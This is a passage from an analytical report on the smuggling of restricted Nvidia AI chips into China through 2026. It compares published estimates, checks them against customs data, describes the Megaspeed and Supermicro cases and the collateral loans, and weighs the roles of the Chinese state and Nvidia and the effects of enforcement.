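| Resale | 40 vendors | 76,000 |
| Resale | 200 chips per vendor a year | 18,000 |
| Diversion | As above | 620,000 |
| Diversion | 80% of diversion detected | 190,000 |
| Diversion | 10% of diversion detected | 1.5 million |
| Diversion | Megaspeed diverted nothing | 440,000 |
| Diversion | Both big allegations true in full | 920,000 |

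At a detection rate of 80%, the diversion estimate falls below the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list because Epoch discounts the allegations before adjusting for detection. The bottom of the range can therefore be right only if many of the existing allegations are wrong.

The Megaspeed row shows an awkward feature of the method, which applies the detection rate to everything. For every H100-equivalent of Megaspeed chips counted as smuggled, the method adds more than three H100-equivalents of undetected smuggling. If the missing GPUs turn up in a Malaysian warehouse, the estimate falls by about 180,000, even though finding them would reveal little about what other companies had done.

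Large schemes are also easier to detect than small ones. Buying $2.5 billion worth of servers creates invoices and shipping records, and dozens of people know about it. Huge schemes make up nine-tenths of the list, so if investigators find, say, half of them and a tenth of the small ones, dividing the list's total by 25% gives too high an estimate. With those illustrative rates and the discounted figures above, the estimate would be about 500,000. On the other hand, cases take a long time to become public. Epoch AI notes the long gap in the Supermicro case between the US government's hold on shipments to the company and the indictment. The charges against Greg Lui, over more than $300 million worth of servers, came six months after Epoch AI's estimate.

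Epoch AI's resale estimate can count the same chips more than once. It multiplies the number of vendors by sales per vendor, so a resold server counts once for each seller. If a third of all chips passed through two vendors, sales would exceed chips by a third, and Epoch AI's account of the method includes no deduction for this. A case that appears on the lists for both of Epoch AI's methods does not count twice in the total, because Epoch AI does not add the two methods together.

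In estimating how many chips were diverted, Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the Supermicro employees' main customer as separate, partly because press reports named other suppliers for Megaspeed. Prosecutors later linked some Supermicro servers to Megaspeed, but any resulting overlap would be small compared with the uncertainty about Megaspeed.

The agreement between the three estimates does little to confirm them, because they all rely on the same handful of articles from July and August 2024. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS. Epoch AI took its vendor numbers from CNAS too, and thanks Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria for feedback. If the Journal had found 40 sellers that summer, every resale estimate since would probably be lower. Epoch AI's case list is the main new evidence, and two cases account for nine-tenths of it.

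### A check from customs data

Trade statistics offer a check that does not depend on the 2024 articles. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares the two countries' records of their server trade. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported $0.6 billion of server exports to China. One would expect this $3.2 billion gap if exporters hid the destination from Malaysia and importers declared the goods to Chinese customs, as Chinese law generally allows.

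There are innocent explanations for part of the gap. If a server goes from Malaysia to China through Hong Kong, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. Some of the servers may also contain no restricted chips.

If the whole gap were smuggled AI servers, it would equal about 85,000 H100-equivalents at the maker's price that Epoch AI reports for Mike's H100 deal, or nearly 200,000 if the servers all held B200s. This one country would then account for between an eighth and a third of the 660,000 median. Chips also reached China through Thailand, Singapore, Taiwan and the United States, and some surely crossed the border undeclared, so the customs data fit a total in the hundreds of thousands much better than one in the tens of thousands. They can't show whether the total is closer to 400,000 or a million. The customs analysis uses new data, but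 its analyst, Juniewicz, also wrote Epoch AI's April estimate.

### The share of China's computing capacity

Epoch AI describes its median estimate of smuggled chips as roughly a third of China's total. The rest, about 1.2 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents, are chips that China bought lawfully or made itself. Across the published 90% interval, the smuggled share would range from about a fifth to a little over half.

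ChinaTalk separately counted the other sources and reached nearly the same total, with 460,000 H100-equivalents bought legally from abroad and 904,000 from Chinese-made chips, mostly Huawei's. Its estimate of smuggling is lower, and puts smuggled chips at a quarter of the capacity inside China. ChinaTalk notes the odd result that China had smuggled in about as much foreign capacity as it had bought legally.

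The share changes considerably if rented chips are included. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use just over a million H100-equivalents in data centres abroad, which brings the total to 2.8 million. Smuggled chips are then about 16% of what China can use, or 22% using Epoch AI's median estimate. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, concludes that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI capacity. ChinaTalk's figures put this combined share at 52%.

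Nick Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, also published by ChinaTalk, estimates how much capacity Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. It calculates a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents, and also arrives at 2.8 million by assuming that China uses only 20% of its fleet at any time. Zakaria calls the agreement surprising, but it is less impressive because it depends on that assumption. At 40%, the total would be 1.4 million.

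CNAS's shares are lower because they cover only the chips that China acquired during 2024. Its median estimates were that smuggled chips provided 10% of the new capacity for training models and 6% of the new capacity for running them, with ranges up to 40% and 30%. The H20, which was suited to running models, was still legal then, and CNAS assumed that Huawei could assemble around a million of its best AI chips from parts made in Taiwan. ChinaTalk later estimated 650,000. With fewer Huawei chips and no H20s, the same number of smuggled chips would be a larger share of the total.

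Smuggled chips make up 3% of the world's AI chips but a third of China's. Nvidia calls chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a description that is defensible only for the global share.

Even with smuggled chips, Chinese companies own far less AI capacity than American ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that, excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that it added smuggled chips to its ownership data on 30 April, the day after publishing its estimate of them. The median estimate would raise China's share to about 8%, and the upper end of 1.6 million to only about 13%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the combined share of Amazon, Google,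 Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71%. It also reports, based on customs records, that about 10% of the AI capacity sold since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there.

### Estimates for 2026

The detailed models all stop at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI declined to predict how the trade would change after that. The rules had loosened on paper and the authorities had broken up several large operations, both of which might reduce smuggling. Prices rose in 2026, but demand also grew, so the increase does not show whether smuggling grew or shrank.

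The only market-wide figure from late 2026 is far higher than any earlier one. Tom's Hardware's November article *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* cites "leading analysts" who claim that smugglers have moved up to 1.5 million Nvidia GPUs, and more than 1.5 gigawatts of banned chips, into China.

The two numbers match if every chip draws 1,000 watts, the rating of a B200. But 1.5 million B200s would be 3.75 million H100-equivalents, a third more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all the AI computing power China owned or rented a few months earlier. With Epoch AI's 2025 mix of older and newer chips, the total would be about 2.6 million H100-equivalents, four times the median estimate for the end of 2025. Smugglers would have had to bring in about a million chips in under eleven months, compared with 280,000 in all of 2025, even though B300 servers were reportedly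 out of stock in Shenzhen.

The power figure is more plausible if it refers to whole data centres, which draw roughly twice as much power as the chips inside them. In that case, 1.5 gigawatts would support about 1.1 million H100s or 750,000 B200s. That is equivalent to 1.1 to 1.9 million H100s, which ranges from well within Epoch AI's interval to somewhat above it. The power figure also covers most of a year of smuggling beyond the period in Epoch AI's estimate.

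## Whether the trade is an organised industry

The Information called the trade an industry in a headline in August 2024, and many accounts have repeated the word. It makes a practical difference: a gang may collapse when its leaders go to prison, whereas an industry can replace the people it loses. Here, an **organised industry** is a trade that meets five tests:

1. People and firms specialise in different parts of the work.
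2. Supply is regular enough for buyers to plan around.
3. Products and terms are standard, so strangers can deal with each other.
4. Some firms handle large orders repeatedly.
5. The trade recovers after enforcement.

An industry in this sense does not need anyone in charge, unlike a single criminal organisation, whose leaders assign the work and divide the money, or a state programme, whose officials decide what to buy and who gets it. An industry may include several gangs, and a government may benefit from it without running it.

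### Roles, supply and terms

The trade most clearly resembles an organised industry in its specialisation. It has couriers, brokers, distributors, vendors and repairers. The December 2026 indictment in the Supermicro case adds an alleged financier, Shuwei Shao, who is accused of paying for servers for Megaspeed and its customers, according to *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026) describes another alleged task, deceiving inspectors, in which the conspirators showed them "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of machines that had already gone to China.

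A Financial Times investigation, carried in The Business Times' *Alice Huang's links to the chip underworld* (2026), divides the large-scale trade into three groups: companies that can lawfully buy and distribute the chips, customers that US rules allow, and an underground network that moves the goods into China and the money out. The newspaper found that the companies did not necessarily know about the whole operation. Companies in ordinary supply chains may not either, although a gang also has reasons to keep its members ignorant.

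Supply was regular in 2024, when some vendors restocked every month, and in mid-2025, when buyers could collect B200 servers on the spot. By December 2026 it was much less regular: B300 servers were out of stock and buyers were settling for older chips.

The trade's use of standard terms is well documented. Sellers quote a price for an eight-chip server much as they would for any other commodity, and they use deposits, escrow and warranties. Companies in China also borrow against these servers.

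### Servers as collateral

Bloomberg found in loan filings that two Shanghai companies had used Nvidia's newest hardware to raise money, according to its story *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), which The Business Times carried. Shanghai Shuoyao borrowed 96 million yuan ($14 million) from a bank against equipment that included a GB300 rack, a cabinet with 72 chips. At that November's gray-market price for an eight-chip B300 server, 72 chips would have cost about $25 million, so the bank lent a little over half the rack's apparent value. That would be a normal margin of safety if the rack was the main collateral.

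The other company, Shanghai Kezhan, borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 and listed a GB200 server. The loan was more than twice what distributors had asked for a GB200 rack a few months earlier, so the lender must have also relied on other assets or income.

Reuters found that companies linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, had used up to 764 AI servers and modules to get more of these loans, according to The News International's *Firms linked to Alice Huang get exposed* (2026). Their value in the filings was $270 million, or about $353,000 each, near the lower end of what an eight-chip server cost in China in 2025.

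The filings do not name Nvidia. According to The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), The New York Times identified the chips in nearly 400 servers by comparing serial numbers in the filings with records on the websites of Supermicro and the Taiwanese maker Gigabyte. Most of the servers had H100s or H200s, and 28 had Blackwell chips. The companies were in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui. All three newsrooms used similar filings about related companies, so their totals should not be added together. Open Magazine's *Alice Huang-linked firms tied to $301 million China AI hardware trail* (2026) reports that the hardware's export history is unknown.

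The loans are good evidence of an established market. A lender that accepts a smuggled server as collateral presumably expects to be able to sell it on the gray market if the borrower defaults. The borrowers also let their servers' serial numbers be registered with China's central bank, which suggests they had little fear of the Chinese authorities.

### Repeat business and shared people

Several firms have handled more than one large order. Gate of the Era received at least two shipments of a few hundred servers each, and Hao Global ordered 300 baseboards a few months after buying 60. In the Supermicro case, Shao and the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, allegedly worked together for much of 2025. The indictment includes a photograph of both men at an American manufacturer's office around January 2025, six months before Liaw requested 256 servers.

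Customers help to pay for these purchases. Fortune Global's money covered Hao Global's deposit to Lenovo. On a much larger scale, Alibaba lent money to Megaspeed through subsidiaries in 2024, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in China Money Network's *Nvidia Chip Pitch Tied to China Scrutiny as Alice Huang Cited Alibaba* (2026). Those loans may have paid only for chips that Alibaba rented abroad, but they helped to build a company that prosecutors now allege also diverted chips.

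Some cases that first looked separate have people in common. Shao connects the Supermicro case to Megaspeed. Li Ming, one of the men charged with fraud in Singapore in February 2025, had worked for years with Alice Huang and her husband, Kang Wei, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *FT Ties Alice Huang to $7.5 Billion Nvidia Chip Smuggling Network* (Faisal, 2026). The three set up a cloud-computing venture, Century Longteng, in 2021. The New York Times found that Wuhu Century Longteng, an Anhui company that Kang chaired until 2024, had received some of the servers listed in the loan filings.

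The Supermicro, Megaspeed and Singapore cases account for about 95% of the computing capacity on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. If these links are real, nearly all the large-scale diversion investigators have found would have involved people who knew each other or knew someone in common.

Shared acquaintances do not prove that the trade is one organisation. Megaspeed says that Shuwei Shao was never an employee and that it never authorised him to act for it (The Express Tribune's *Megaspeed says it never authorised Chinese businessman Shuwei Shao to act* (2026)). There are no reports that Alice Huang faces charges. The Singapore police investigated her over Megaspeed's purchases and found insufficient evidence of an offence.

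### Three descriptions of the trade

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) judged that independent entrepreneurs were doing more of the smuggling than "sophisticated state-backed" networks. It gave three reasons to expect larger and more formal operations later. AI would become a higher priority for China's government, companies and military. The gap between the chips China could buy lawfully and the best ones would widen, because the US limits were fixed while chips kept improving. There would also be many more restricted chips in the world to divert.

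This forecast proved largely accurate. By August 2024, The Information described an industry in which an appliance company could order 2,400 H100s through a broker. American prosecutions have since focused on a few large purchasing channels, surrounded by a changing set of brokers and front companies.

These accounts describe different years and different levels of the trade. A reporter in Huaqiangbei meets small independent sellers, while a prosecutor with Supermicro's emails finds a few people who order servers by the thousand. Both can exist at once, with the small sellers depending on the large buyers.

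### Whether the vendors share a few sources

A single smuggling channel could have supplied most of the $1 billion of sales that the Financial Times documented. If the Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro case paid $510 million for the servers that allegedly reached China in April and May 2025, they would have resold for roughly $650 to $850 million at that period's markups. However, nobody has shown that these servers were part of the sales the newspaper documented.

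The scarcity of B300 servers after the March 2026 charges also suggests that the trade depends on a few suppliers. If there were hundreds of independent suppliers, losing one should have made little difference. But other suppliers may have stopped selling because they were afraid, which would also have made the servers scarce.

US officials allege a much larger diversion, of about 240,000 chips worth $7.5 billion, by the network around Alice Huang, according to Faisal. That would be more than half of all the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. The figure also exceeds the roughly 136,000 GPUs that Megaspeed is known to have imported, so it must either include other companies' purchases or be too high.

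However, vendors have described many sources since 2023, including surplus stock from server makers and small importers in several countries. C4ADS found 50 separate shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Gaming cards such as the RTX 5090 probably come from ordinary retailers and distributors, because large server schemes would not supply them. The trade in complete servers therefore looks much more concentrated than the trade in cards.

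Serial numbers could settle whether the trade in servers is organised. Supermicro and Gigabyte presumably know which customer first bought each machine. If servers from twenty unrelated Chinese sellers were traced to two or three customers in Southeast Asia, the sellers would be retail outlets for a few importers. If they were traced to a hundred small resellers, the large prosecutions would have made the trade look more concentrated than it is. The sample would have to include machines from small sellers as well as from companies that borrow from banks, because large borrowers are more likely to have large suppliers.

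### The Chinese state's part

Chinese authorities clearly tolerate the trade. Selling a restricted chip is generally legal in China, and universities publish their purchases of such chips.

Public money is also involved. A finance-leasing company wholly owned by a Shanghai government agency made the 90 million yuan loan against the GB200 server. Stanciuc (2026), in *Alice Huang chip network*, relays a New York Times finding that $3.6 billion of Chinese state money went to companies tied to Huang's family. This goes beyond tolerating the trade, since the money helped companies that owned restricted chips. It does not amount to directing the trade, which would mean that officials ordered the smuggling, chose the suppliers or decided who got the chips. State-owned lenders finance a large part of the Chinese economy, including many legitimate data centres, and a local agency that wants a data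 centre in its district may not ask where the servers came from.

Some observers go further and see state involvement. Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026) quotes a comment from CNN's reporting that it is hard not to see a "Chinese state-sponsored network" in Megaspeed's rise. Two allegations support this view. The indictment describes Shao's electronics company as affiliated with the Chinese military, and the New York Times reports that US intelligence officials concluded that Alice Huang gave information to China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing calls the spying claim a smear, and the US attorney general said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion on it. Even if the claim is true, the ministry may have wanted to learn what Nvidia's chief executive was thinking without being involved in buying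 servers.

Beijing's chip policy is the best argument against the idea that the state directs the smuggling. The government restricted imports of the H20 and H200 and pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, and customs officers blocked H200s that Washington had approved. A government organising purchases of American chips would have little reason to turn away licensed ones, which are cheaper and come with Nvidia's support. Beijing might, however, want most companies to buy from Huawei while a few leading laboratories quietly got the best hardware. Nothing published has shown officials allocating smuggled chips in this way.

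There is therefore good evidence of tolerance and local finance, but central direction is unproven. The trade probably does not need it, because the profits are large enough to attract people.

### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia was the most prominent sceptic for most of this period. In 2025 it said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. That spring the AI company Anthropic, which was arguing for tighter export controls, wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters, and Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". Customs officers had seized goods hidden in both ways, but these were ordinary processors and old graphics cards, so Nvidia's objection to the examples had some merit. The examples were also unrepresentative, because the trade mostly moves servers as freight.

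The serial number in Shanghai Shuoyao's loan documents suggests that an Nvidia GB300 rack reached Shanghai, although Jensen Huang once claimed that Nvidia's largest systems were too big to smuggle. A GB300 rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms and is the size of a very large refrigerator, but smugglers can move one by lorry or container ship with false paperwork.

Nvidia's better argument is that smuggled hardware makes little sense without its support. This probably applies most to the newest racks, in which dozens of chips must work as one machine and a fault in the cooling or the network can stop them all. The repair workshops have shown that owners of single servers can manage without Nvidia. The lack of support gives buyers a reason to pay less or to prefer renting abroad, but it evidently hasn't stopped them from buying.

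Megaspeed also said in December 2025 that BIS, a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia had inspected it over six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers. Nvidia was still saying in November 2026 that the claims had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026).

Criticism of Nvidia's checks had been growing by then. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 B300 servers and called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure" (*Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China*, China Economic Review, 2026, citing the Financial Times). In early October, US officials had reportedly pointed to gaps in the company's due diligence (Dent, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, 2026). The following month, in a letter organised by an advocacy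 group, 15 national security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to examine whether Nvidia had "deliberately blinded itself" to violations (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026).

### Huang's testimony

Huang changed his position on 3 December 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). He had not publicly acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

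According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), he also said that Nvidia came to suspect Megaspeed when it refused to let Nvidia employees look at some boxed servers during a site visit. Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on the list of companies it would not supply, in June 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that the claims had been debunked that year. Later inspections may have satisfied Nvidia about the boxes, but if so, Huang's account omits an important part of what happened.

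*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. That could be true, because a company can follow the rules on its own sales while its customers' customers break them. But the same week, Nvidia told the US securities regulator that its quarterly report would be late, partly because it was examining possible export violations.

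Huang's testimony settles whether smuggling happens, since he had nothing to gain from exaggerating it. But he did not give a figure for its size or describe how smugglers organise themselves, so his testimony is little help in judging whether the trade is an organised industry.

### Whether enforcement shrank the trade or moved it

Recovery after enforcement is the hardest of the five tests to judge. The trade had recovered before. After Washington tightened its rules in late 2023, vendors disappeared from SEG Plaza and one said the business had gone further underground, but by July 2024 more than 70 distributors were advertising openly.

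The Supermicro case is an example of a single supply chain recovering from a ban. Supermicro says it blocked Megaspeed from its business in February 2025. If the indictment is right, Liaw's order through the Japanese front company came that spring, so the ban held for a few months at most. It failed because someone senior inside Supermicro was allegedly working around it, and a typical smuggler could not count on that kind of help.

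Pressure on the trade was much greater in 2026. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that eleven people were charged in American cases filed over about a year, and that two of them had pleaded guilty. Taiwan and Malaysia opened investigations, and in November Washington began requiring licences for five countries. Nvidia said it would hire a chief compliance officer and require overseas buyers to run software that tracks the location of its chips.

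Smugglers bought more in Europe and dealt more in single chips, and gaming cards became much more expensive. Other routes may run through the United States. CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies there had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). These deals need not involve smuggling, but they put more companies between the American seller and the final user.

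The trade in new, complete servers probably shrank as well. The empty stocks in Shenzhen, the smaller capacity of the European routes and the divergence between Chinese and American rents together indicate that supply fell, at least in the last months of the year. High prices alone would not show this.

American enforcement mostly reaches the people who buy chips abroad, and rarely those who sell them in China. Shopkeepers in Huaqiangbei were still offering restricted chips in November 2026. Hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips are probably already in the country, and they can keep vendors, repairers and lenders in business for years. If the large channels stay closed, the trade may come to resemble the one CNAS described in 2023, with many small importers, but it would also have a large second-hand market that did not exist then.

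The profits make a lasting closure unlikely. At the 30% markup of 2024, a smuggler who lost 23% of the servers only broke even. A B300 server costs about $550,000 in the United States and sells for $3 million in China, so a smuggler could lose four out of five and still cover the purchase price. Few servers may actually sell for $3 million, but even at half that price a smuggler could lose more than 60% and break even. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) points out that the agency that has to catch replacement importers is short of money. A fall in Chinese server prices during 2027, with demand still strong and no new licensed supply, would be a good sign that new importers had taken over.
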